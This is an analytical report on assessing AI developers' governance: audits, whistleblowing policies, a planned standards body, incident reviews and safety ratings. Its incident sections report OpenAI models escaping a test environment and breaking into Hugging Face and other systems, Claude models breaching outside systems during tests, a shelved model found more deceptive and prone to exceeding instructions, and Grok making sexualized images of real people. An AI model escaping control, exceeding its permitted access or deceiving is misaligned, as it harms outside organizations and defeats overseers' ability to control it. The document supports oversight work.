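People use the word "audit" for several different checks:

| Check | What it examines | Who usually pays | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | What a model can do, and how well its safeguards work | The developer, or a government institute that runs its own tests | The safety team and executives, with a summary for the public |
| Internal audit | Whether the company's controls are well designed and work in practice | The developer | The board and executives |
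| External audit | Whether controls work, or whether a company's claim is true | The developer | The board, and anyone else the contract allows |
| Compliance review | Whether the company followed a particular set of rules, such as its safety framework | The developer | The board, and sometimes a regulator or the public |

In the imagined launch, a model evaluation shows that the model can break into a company network. A compliance review would check whether the company then did what its safety framework requires. An internal audit might find that the launch system lets a product manager release a model while the safety team is still testing it. An external audit could confirm some of these findings for people who have no reason to take the company's word.

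A company can do well on one check and badly on another. For example, a company that fully follows its safety framework will pass a compliance review even if the framework is weak. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues described several outside evaluations of frontier models and security certificates. They found little evidence that anyone was checking the developers' governance as a whole or whether developers followed their own frameworks.

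### Designing an internal audit unit

The head of internal audit, often called the chief audit executive, should report directly to the board. This person proposes a plan of audits for the coming year, and the board or one of its committees approves it. If the chief executive controlled the plan, they could limit the audits to minor matters such as travel expenses.

The audit plan can cover models, the systems around them and the people who make decisions about them. An audit of only one of these can miss a serious fault. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had written procedures and a risk register but failed to fix known security flaws, which hackers exploited in 2017. An auditor who read only the procedures might have thought the company was well run. Similarly, examining a developer's monitoring can show whether the company would notice a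 jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

In their sample plan, Gomez and colleagues allow 100 days of work for an audit of how a developer tests its models for hacking ability, 100 for its safety filters and 80 for its incident response. Five auditors would need four weeks for each of the longer audits. A developer that releases a model every 12 days would release at least two more in that time, so it makes more sense for auditors to check the testing process than to repeat the tests on every model.

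The plan can also go out of date. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. A plan written in August might have given hacking too little attention. Gomez and colleagues recommend revising the plan during the year. For unexpected problems, they suggest rapid reviews of six to eight weeks, which give the board less certainty than a full audit.

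A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or do both. Its own auditors know the systems and can work without sending secrets outside the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly but knows less about how the company works. The British bank Monzo began by outsourcing its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work with outside specialists, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. Gomez and colleagues favor a permanent head of audit who works inside the AI developer and brings in specialists as needed. Auditors recruited from the safety team should not audit controls they recently helped build.

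What auditors can conclude depends on what they can see:

| Information | Examples | What it helps an auditor judge |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Policies, organization charts, board minutes | What the company intends to do |
| Procedural | Test methods, system documentation | Whether a control is well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedure |
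| Technical | Logs, full test results, the model itself | Whether automated controls work |

Boeing had documented procedures for building the 737 MAX, but audits that looked at the actual work found that staff systematically failed to follow them. An auditor who saw only the documents would have missed this.

Technical information is the most dangerous to share, because a thief with a copy of a model could remove its safeguards. A developer can reduce this risk by having auditors work in a secure room with no way to copy files, or by limiting what they can see and for how long. OpenAI set such limits when it let Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, inspect the private reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

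Auditors give *reasonable assurance* when they have enough evidence to state that a control works. They give *limited assurance* when they did less work or saw less evidence, and can then usually state only that they found nothing wrong. A board that receives limited assurance should ask which reason applies. If the auditors had enough time but executives refused to give them the logs, that refusal may matter more than the report.

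### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the imagined developer tells its board that it tests every model before launch. That claim is too broad to check, so an auditor narrows it to the claim that, for every launch in the past year, the public received the same version the safety team tested. She can test this with cryptographic fingerprints, as Gomez and colleagues suggest. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a model's files that changes if anyone alters them.

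She first gets a list of launches from the system that puts models into service, because the safety team's list would leave out any launch the team never heard about. She picks 12 at random from the 40 launches, which include small updates. For each, she compares the fingerprint in the test report with that of the launched model.

Nine pairs match. In two other cases, staff changed the model after the tests and retested it, but filed the new report in the wrong place, which was a harmless error. In the last case, the product team changed the model two days before launch and nobody repeated the tests.

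One failure in 12 suggests about three in 40, but she can't be sure from such a small sample. She was also somewhat lucky to find it. If three of the 40 launches were faulty, a random sample of 12 would miss all three about 33 percent of the time. Because comparing fingerprints is cheap, she checks the other 28 launches and finds two more failures. She then reports to the board:

| Part of the report | Entry |
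|---|---|
| Finding | The company launched 3 of 40 models in a version that the safety team had not tested |
| Rating | High |
| Possible effect | A dangerous ability reaches the public without anyone at the company knowing |
| Recommendation | Make the launch system block any model whose fingerprint does not match a finished test report |
| Management's response | Agreed |
| Owner and deadline | Head of engineering, 30 days |

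After 30 days, the auditor should confirm that the block works before closing the finding, rather than take the head of engineering's word for it. She checks every launch since her report and asks an engineer to try launching an untested model in a practice environment. If the attempt succeeds, the finding stays open and the board hears that it is overdue. A short deadline matters because a company that releases a model every 12 days would launch about seven more during a 90-day repair.

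This audit would not show whether the tests were any good, which would take a separate, harder audit. But auditors can find simple faults that would otherwise go unnoticed until it is too late. In a sample finding by Gomez and colleagues, a developer routinely deletes records of conversations before anyone can use them to investigate an incident. They recommend keeping suspicious conversations longer, such as for 90 days.

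### What makes an external audit worth having

A company usually chooses and pays its external auditor. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their outside testers, and that other companies disclosed little about their testers' independence or freedom to publish. Payment alone is not a good reason to dismiss an audit, since companies also pay their financial auditors. The risk of a lenient audit is greater if the auditor also sells the company other services. A firm that earns $2 million from an audit and $10 million from advising the same company has $12 million to lose by writing a harsh report. A committee of independent directors should choose the auditor, and the auditor should not sell the company advice.

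External auditors also need access. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage, METR relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions. It could still identify where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. But an auditor who works this way has to rely on the people answering to be honest and to know what is happening in their company.

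A full audit report could teach attackers how to get around the safeguards, so some details may need to stay private. The contract should at least let the auditor publish its conclusions and say what it examined and what the company would not show it. METR did roughly this in its October assessment of Anthropic, which described the evidence the company had redacted.

Few developers had come close to this by the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. One of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit", and another that Google DeepMind had "no formal audit". The companies that signed the Joint Commitment have since promised to hire external auditors by December 31, but those auditors will have few agreed standards to follow.

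### The standards body that three developers are planning

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to write such standards themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were creating a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary of The Information's reporting, it would:

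- set qualifications for independent auditors,
- support outside tests of models before release,
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and
- specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises.

The companies are modelling SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). FINRA can fine brokers or ban them from the industry, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. SAFA would have no such supervisor, and its powers over a developer that failed an audit are not publicly known.

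The developers first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). 李 reports that the White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

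Much about SAFA is undecided. Its planners disagree about whether it should test models itself, since a center in the US Commerce Department already does some of this testing. They do not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA's rules could shut out competitors, especially developers of open models.

The larger problem is that three of the companies needing audits would help decide who is qualified to audit them. Strict qualifications could exclude critical auditors as well as incompetent ones. Paul Christiano, reportedly a candidate for scientific adviser, has the expertise but sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so he would be advising on standards for a company he helps oversee. SAFA would be more credible if most of its directors had no ties to the developers and if it published its reasons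 for rejecting an auditor.

### Whether an audit without agreed standards gives false comfort

Auditors can already certify some useful facts, but not the ones that the public probably cares about most:

| An auditor could certify now | An auditor could not certify |
|---|---|
| The company tested the version of the model that it launched | The tests would reveal every dangerous ability |
| A filter blocked 95 percent of a fixed set of dangerous requests | The filter will block 95 percent of next month's attacks |
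| The safety team's recommendation reached the directors before launch | The directors made the right decision |
| Only approved staff have permission to copy the model | No foreign intelligence service can steal it |

A customer who reads that a model has "passed an independent audit" may assume that the auditor certified everything in the right-hand column. Without agreed standards, one auditor might approve a filter that another would reject, and a developer could hire the more lenient one. Gomez and colleagues note that people see the market for AI audits as a "wild west". On this view, a bad audit could be worse than none, because directors and officials who trust it may stop looking for problems themselves.

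The usual reply is that standards grow out of practice, as they did in financial auditing. In 1938, investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had reported about $19 million in inventory and customer debts that did not exist. Its auditors had largely followed normal practice at the time, which did not require them to inspect the inventory. The next year, the accountants' professional body made such checks standard. Auditors could learn from this failure only because companies had hired them before the standards were perfect.

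The reply is right about how standards develop, but the same history shows that the process can be slow and harmful. American auditors oversaw themselves for decades. Congress did not create an independent body to inspect the auditors of listed companies until 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Developers of frontier models may not have decades, and much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on people who never chose to rely on the audit.

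AI developers should therefore hire auditors now, but the auditors should publish exactly what they checked and never describe a model simply as safe. A statement such as "We compared 40 launches with their test reports and found three mismatches" is useful even without an agreed standard. Laws such as Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits, may speed up the adoption of audits, although the Future of Life Institute's reviewers warned that such laws will matter only if governments enforce them rigorously.

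### What a sound policy for staff warnings contains

Auditors can miss problems they never think to look for. If a manager told testers to stop recording bad results, the auditor who compared fingerprints would not find out, but the testers would know. A policy for staff warnings, often called a whistleblowing policy, should make it safe and easy for them to report this.

Suppose a tester thinks her manager is hiding the network test from the directors. She needs more than one channel for reporting it, including one that bypasses the executives. She may also want to stay anonymous, so the system should let investigators send her questions without learning who she is. Even then, if only five people ran the test, her manager can guess who reported it.

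Testers who report a danger also need protection. The policy should ban dismissal, demotion and other retaliation, and state that no confidentiality agreement prevents testers from reporting a danger to the authorities. It should make clear what they may tell outsiders. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 disagreed with the company about the rules for confidential information, and testers who have watched such a dispute may decide to keep quiet.

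The investigators should understand AI and should not work for anyone accused in the warning. The Future of Life Institute's criteria, which draw on international standards, include confirming receipt within seven days and giving the reporter feedback within three months. Those deadlines may suit a fraud inquiry, but they are far too long when the warning concerns a launch eight days away. An AI developer also needs an urgent route, with someone on call who can take a warning to the directors the same day.

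Finally, the board should receive serious warnings directly, along with regular figures on other warnings. Meta told the Institute that it was developing a process for sending reports of AI risks to an internal governance group, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, but did not mention the board. Omitting the board would be a serious weakness if a warning concerned the chief AI officer's own decision.

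California's SB 53 requires parts of such a policy. Developers may not retaliate against certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on the investigation, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly. Illinois's SB 315 has similar protections against retaliation and requires an anonymous channel. The EU's code of practice is milder. It lists informing workers each year about the company's whistleblower policy as one sign of a healthy risk culture.

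SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who discovered such a risk would have to rely on other laws. So would a safety researcher who warned that a chatbot was encouraging users' delusions, since that probably would not count as a catastrophic risk. A company can easily extend its own policy to cover both cases.

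### How the companies' policies compare with their records

Only two of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Anthropic and OpenAI, publish a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and Meta shared details of theirs in a survey. The Institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 points, which it grouped into five parts:

| Part of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
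|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Warnings specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| **Average** | **5.7** | **5.4** | **5.6** | **4.7** |

None of the other five companies averaged more than 1. The four leaders' policies are good at inviting warnings but much weaker on what happens afterward. Only OpenAI scored any points for confirming receipt within seven days, and only Google scored any for letting staff appeal the result of an investigation. None of the nine companies scored any points for monitoring retaliation after a case ends. Meta scored 2 for checking its system, all of it for staff training.

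The Institute gave a zero whenever it found no information, so some of these companies may have good procedures that they don't disclose. The averages also hide important differences. Anthropic got full marks and OpenAI got none for letting investigators and anonymous staff write to each other, but the scores were reversed for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring wrote to top executives, so it would be worth finding out whether they knew about that channel and, if so, why they didn't use it.

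A good policy also doesn't guarantee that staff who raise concerns will be treated well. The Institute's reviewers thought that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. They were most critical of Meta, which obtained an emergency ruling from an arbitrator against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had written a critical memoir. The ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta says she broke an agreement she signed when she left.

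The other cases are less clear. OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, but cited an unrelated accusation of discrimination. A Google DeepMind engineer claims that he lost his job for protesting against the company's military work for Israel, which Google denies. A Google sales employee claimed that the company retaliated after she reported a manager, but a judge dismissed all of her claims. Companies sometimes have unrelated reasons for dismissing people who raised concerns, so accusations alone don't prove retaliation. The Institute found no reported cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but that could also be because employees are too afraid to report them.

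An assessor can learn more from figures the company already has: how many warnings it received last year, how many reached the directors, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who gave their names have since left. Suppose 40 people reported concerns under their own names and 12 of them (30 percent) left within a year, compared with 12 percent of all staff. Unhappy people are more likely both to complain and to resign, so the difference wouldn't prove retaliation, but it would be a good reason for the directors to interview those 12 people themselves.

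## Using incidents to test whether governance works

A company's policies and audits describe how it expects to handle danger, and an incident is a chance to see how it handled a real one. Incidents are also among the few occasions when outsiders learn what happened inside a developer, because journalists, investigators and courts start asking for documents. For each incident, an assessor can ask:

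1. **What did the company know before the harm, who knew it, and when?**
2. **Who could have acted?** A tester who can stop a test is in a different position from one who can only send an e-mail.
3. **What did those people decide, and why?** Reasons that they wrote down at the time are better evidence than explanations they gave later.
4. **How quickly did the company stop the harm and disclose it?** A company may be fast at one and slow at the other.
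5. **What did the company change?**
6. **Did the same failure happen again after the change?**

Finding out who knew about the danger before an incident helps to locate the fault. If nobody at the company knew, its monitoring was probably weak. If testers knew but executives never heard, the company needs better channels for warnings. If executives heard and went ahead anyway, the problem is their judgment or incentives, and more monitoring won't help much.

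Hindsight makes it hard to judge fairly how staff handled an incident. Once people know that a breach followed an alert, the alert's importance looks obvious, although staff may have seen hundreds of similar alerts with no breach. An assessor should list what staff knew at the time and judge their decision on that alone.

But even after a long record of false alarms, a company isn't always justified in ignoring the next alert. Suppose one alert in 300 comes before a breach that costs outsiders $50 million, and pausing a test to investigate costs $100,000 each time and would prevent the breach. With these invented figures, ignoring an alert costs outsiders an average of about $167,000 ($50 million ÷ 300), which is more than the cost of pausing. The company should pause every time, even though 299 of the 300 pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary.

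Counting public incidents can also punish companies for being open. If one developer has ten incidents and discloses nine, while another has 30 and discloses three, the second will look three times as safe. OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behavior by its models in September 2026, along with a new system for tracking and publishing such cases, according to NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). If an assessor simply added those six to OpenAI's incident total, the company would have scored better by not disclosing them.

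Recording who discovered each incident is fairer. A company that finds a problem itself and reports it promptly deserves credit for its monitoring and honesty, whatever the incident reveals about its other controls. It doesn't deserve credit for either if it learns of the problem from the victim or a journalist.

### Warnings that OpenAI did not act on

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during tests of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and several other organizations. On August 26, OpenAI published its own report on the incident. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) and *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) draw on that report and an outside investigation to describe several missed chances to intervene. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging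 Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes an earlier missed chance, and The New York Times reported the staff e-mails.

| Date | Sign of trouble | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the breach | Two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests | Executives replied that testing had to move quickly, and the employees say nobody added any protection |
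| May 13 | OpenAI's models took over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site | Missed the probing at the time, according to the researcher who found it in September |
| Late May | An internal team saw models going online without permission | Did not put an end to it |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff investigated and let the evaluation continue |
| July 5 | An outage set off an internal security incident | Still did not realize what the models were doing |
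| July 11 | The models broke into Hugging Face | Needed about another week to work out what had happened |

OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner. It can reasonably say that the signs on May 13 are clearer in hindsight. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, the independent researcher who found the probing, thinks OpenAI could have prevented the July breach if it had noticed the probing, but he and OpenAI both found no evidence that the probing and the breach were connected. Noticing it might not have been enough, since OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity in late May and again in June, and the tests continued.

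Hindsight is a weaker excuse for the June 27 decision to let the evaluation continue, because a different team had already seen models going online when they weren't allowed to. Someone on call who didn't know that could honestly have thought the new alert was harmless, but the decision is much harder to defend if the on-call staff did know. An assessor should ask OpenAI whether the on-call staff had been told what the first team saw, and whether any rule required them to consult someone more senior before letting the evaluation continue.

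The e-mails are the best evidence of a governance failure, because the executives who received them had the time and authority to act. The employees had identified the right problem in advance, but the executives replied about the launch schedule and did not address whether the monitoring was good enough. 杨 reports in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later admitted that the company had not used its existing monitoring tools in this evaluation.

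OpenAI disputes that it ignores such warnings. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said that it takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns, but accepted that it needs to improve faster. His reply appears in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report. Employees also said that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, make most daily security decisions and that Sam Altman is not deeply involved. Under OpenAI's framework, however, Altman or someone he designates decides on releases. The person responsible for the launch date may therefore not have been following the security problems that the date was making worse.

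AsiaOne reports that over the years staff told top executives and the board that outsiders could easily steal OpenAI's technology. Some staff thought management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it is one of the world's most targeted organizations and invests heavily in security. The complaints suggest that the directors had a reason to ask about security before the summer. They don't show that the board knew about the weak monitoring, because they were about people getting in, not models getting out.

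#### How OpenAI stopped, disclosed and investigated the breach

OpenAI was slow to contain the problem. Sabin reports that on July 19, eight days after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models were still breaking into parts of the company's own systems. Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, and OpenAI said the following week, on July 21, that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

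Outsiders then found further incidents, some of which OpenAI acknowledged only after they had become public. OpenAI says it is committed to transparency and to sharing what it learns as its review continues. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees didn't know its models had attacked RubyGems, a library of free software, until an AI safety group called the Nightingale Collective found out. Their ignorance of the attack is evidence of poor monitoring rather than concealment.

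OpenAI deserves credit for inviting METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to investigate, but Jackson and Ford point out how little the investigators could do. Three people had six days to examine more than a thousand long records and over a million messages, and they relied on one of the models involved in the incident to do much of the reading. They had no access to the unreleased model behind 95 percent of the activity.

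OpenAI also limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the signs in May and most of the week when OpenAI was working out what had happened. Even over a longer period, an investigation of what the models did would not show why executives turned down the two employees' request. State officials may be better placed to find out, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and others have asked it to preserve internal documents.

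#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made some expensive changes. These included the August pause in training, although smaller runs continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. One person told reporters that an OpenAI executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

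Most of these changes are to monitoring and engineering. They should help the next time a model misbehaves, but they don't determine what happens when an employee says testing is moving too fast. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may make such warnings less likely. The researchers say their colleagues will now be afraid to speak up, and OpenAI has defended the dismissals, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

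It is too early to say whether the failure has recurred. In September, OpenAI disclosed six cases it had found during the previous months of training and testing, so some may have begun before it tightened its monitoring on August 7. An assessor should ask when each case began, because one that began after the change would be evidence that the new controls aren't working, rather than more evidence about the old ones.

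### Grok's images of real people

xAI's trouble with its chatbot, Grok, in early 2026 was more basic, because Grok seems to have had no effective control to begin with. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok to edit photographs of real women so that they appeared to be wearing very little, and Grok posted the results in public. Some of the photographs were of children.

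The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, so its estimate for children is based on only about 100 pictures. Even if that estimate were several times too high, the number would still be in the thousands.

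This was foreseeable. Apps that "undress" people in photographs had existed for years, and in August 2025 The Verge reported that xAI's video generator had produced topless footage of Taylor Swift for a journalist who had not asked for nudity. An ordinary release review would have included trying to undress a photograph of a real person, which a tester could have done in minutes.

xAI and X, which belonged to the same company, gave several replies. Elon Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors that Grok had made. X said that it would treat people who used Grok to make illegal content as if they had uploaded it themselves. That is a fair way to treat those users, but it does not explain why the tool obeyed them.

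On January 9 the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make the images, but Grok still produced them for subscribers. On January 14 it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reuters journalists then tested Grok and found that it still often produced sexualized images, even when they told it the person had not consented.

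Outsiders can't tell from this whether xAI skipped the test, or ran it and launched the feature anyway. An assessor should ask who approved the feature and which test results that person saw. If there were no results, xAI needs a release process. If someone overrode bad results, a new process would not be enough, because the same person could override that too.

xAI's failure to fix the problem is at least as worrying as the original mistake. After January 14, the company knew exactly what was wrong, had promised to fix it and was under investigation in several countries. A company that can't fix a fault under those conditions is unlikely to do better with one that nobody outside the company has noticed.

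### Meta's rules for chatbots that talk to children

Meta had a process for approving its chatbot rules, and the company approved rules that allowed harmful behavior. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document of more than 200 pages that told Meta's staff and contractors what its chatbots were allowed to say. Under these rules, it was acceptable for a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

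Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. Later that month, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

Stone's word "erroneous" is difficult to reconcile with the list of people who approved the rules. The reviewers may have read the passages and accepted them, or they may have approved a 200-page document without reading all of it. In the first case, a company needs reviewers with better judgment, or some who are free to object. In the second, it needs shorter documents and a rule that a named person must approve each passage about children. Meta could find out which happened by looking at the reviewers' comments on those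 pages.

This process would have scored quite well on a maturity scale. Meta had written the rules down, applied them across its products and had several departments review them. An auditor who compared the chatbots' behavior with the rules could have found that everything was working as intended. That is the main weakness of audits that only check whether a company follows its own procedures, including those that the Joint Commitment requires.

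Having several reviewers also provided less protection than their number suggests. If legal, policy, engineering and the ethicist each had an independent 70 percent chance of objecting to a bad rule, all four would let it through less than 1 percent of the time (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008). That all four approved such an obviously bad rule suggests that their reviews were not independent. Each may have assumed that another had checked the passages about children, or all may have known that management wanted more engaging chatbots.

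Judging this decision requires no hindsight. The fault in Meta's rule was visible in its wording, whereas OpenAI's staff had to guess what would happen after the June 27 alert. Meta also had a public warning in April 2025, when The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's chatbots would hold sexual conversations with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the newspaper's tests unrepresentative but made some changes. A company that took the report seriously would have checked its written rules that month and found the passages about four months before Reuters published them.

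The document does not show how many children had such conversations or what harm they suffered. An assessor can still reach a firm conclusion about Meta's review process, but should leave the figure for realized harm blank until there is better evidence.

### Two models that companies held back

Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. About two months later, on June 9, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

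Here the company knew about the danger before anyone outside was hurt, and it acted. An outside review Epoch AI published in June partly supports the company's judgment. Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

The restriction is weaker evidence about Anthropic's governance process than about its leaders' judgment. The thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy do not cover hacking by users, so no published threshold seems to have required the decision. Different leaders might have decided differently under the same policy. The decision may also have cost Anthropic less than it seems, because a model that is supposedly too dangerous to sell attracts attention, and selected organizations can be valuable customers. An assessor should ask for the recommendation to restrict the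 model, and check whether it was written before the marketing plan and whether anyone senior argued for a wider launch.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a working process, because the model failed the company's own tests. OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that the model, which it had planned to release in October, "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model was more deceptive than earlier ones and more inclined to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. The tendency to exceed instructions resembles what went wrong in July, but this time OpenAI caught the problem before launch.

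Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit but objects to a private company making such a decision. The objection is sound even though the decision was good, because OpenAI had just been through two months of bad publicity and official investigations, and a company under less scrutiny might have released the same model.

OpenAI and Anthropic both did better at stopping launches than at controlling tests. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems during tests. Of the incidents known by mid-August, only OpenAI's involved a model escaping a closed test, according to ABC News. In the others, the developer had given the model internet access, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic's controls therefore failed differently from OpenAI's, but the failures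 exposed people outside the company to the same kind of harm.

A plausible reason for this pattern is that a launch has a date, a person who approves it and a public that will judge the result. A test may begin when one engineer starts a program, with nobody outside the company watching. The pattern may also partly reflect what companies disclose, because they announce the launches they cancel but rarely the tests they stop.

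### Choosing a fair sample of incidents

Successful governance is hard to see because it usually leaves nothing to report. On-call staff at another developer may have seen an alert like OpenAI's on the same day and stopped the test before any organization was breached, in which case journalists would have had no incident to cover. A company may also hide its successes, because announcing that it stopped a dangerous test would reveal that it had been running one.

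Even a public incident can be read as evidence that governance works or that it fails. In October federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne reports that several former employees were not surprised, given the company's lax security. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the company's recent actions "show that programme doing its job". Both could be right, since a company can be good at catching intrusions even if it is bad at preventing them.

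An assessor with access to a company's records can avoid much of this problem by sampling occasions when a control should have worked, whether or not harm followed. Suppose a developer had 900 serious alerts last year, and the assessor picks 60 at random and finds that staff mishandled three. That is 5 percent of the sample, which suggests about 45 mishandled alerts over the year, although with such a small sample the true rate could be from about 1 to 14 percent. Most of the mishandled alerts will have done no harm, so a list of public incidents would have missed them.

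Outsiders can't draw such a sample, but they can sometimes estimate how many incidents nobody has found, using a method similar to the one biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose a company's monitoring found 12 incidents and outside researchers, working separately, found six. If the company had also found three of those six, its monitoring seems to catch about half of all incidents. Its 12 incidents would then be about half of a total of 24. Only 15 are known (12 + 6 − 3), so about nine would remain undiscovered.

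The estimate depends on the two searches being independent. If the company and the researchers both tend to find the most conspicuous incidents, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Outsiders also have little chance of finding an incident that never left the company's computers. The method still explains why RubyGems matters so much, because each incident that outsiders find and the company didn't know about is a reason to think there are more.

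To compare companies, an assessor should set the rules for including incidents before looking at any cases. One reasonable rule, applied to every developer, would be to include all incidents from the past 12 months that the company disclosed or that a news organization confirmed with documents or named sources. The assessor should then ask each company for records, made at the time, of three occasions when it delayed, restricted or cancelled something for safety reasons. Companies will choose flattering examples, but a company's failure to find three would still be informative.

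Incident counts also depend on how heavily a developer's models are tested. According to the Chinese summary of its reporting, The New York Times attributes more than ten of the alarming incidents to OpenAI, more than to any other developer. OpenAI may have worse controls, as some of its critics think, but it may also run more tests or attract more researchers looking for its mistakes. Incidents per thousand tests would be a fairer comparison than totals, but developers don't normally publish how many tests they run.

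Aviation has a way to collect the near misses that all these methods struggle to find. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules. The regulator that does enforce them generally agrees not to use the reports to punish people, except for crimes and accidents. OpenAI's new system for publishing cases of misbehavior is a step in this direction, but OpenAI decides which cases to publish. If developers reported near misses to an independent body that removed the names, staff who stopped a test in time could describe what they did, and other companies could copy it.

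## Scoring a company and comparing the score with its impact

After examining a company's board, release decisions, audits and incidents, an assessor has to reach an overall judgment. Two published ratings score AI developers partly on their governance. The Future of Life Institute issues an AI Safety Index twice a year, most recently in July 2026. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scores companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Other ratings include a UC Berkeley assessment from April 2026, mentioned in eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

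### How the two ratings work

| | Future of Life Institute | *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 12 |
| Evidence | Public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five companies answered | Each company's published safety framework |
| Criteria | 37 indicators in six areas | 65 criteria in four areas |
| Weights | Reviewers choose them within each area | Fixed in advance |
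| Graders | Seven outside experts | SaferAI's own researchers |
| Scale | F (0) to A+ (4.3) | 0 to 100 percent |
| Highest overall score | Anthropic, 2.66 | Anthropic, 34 percent |
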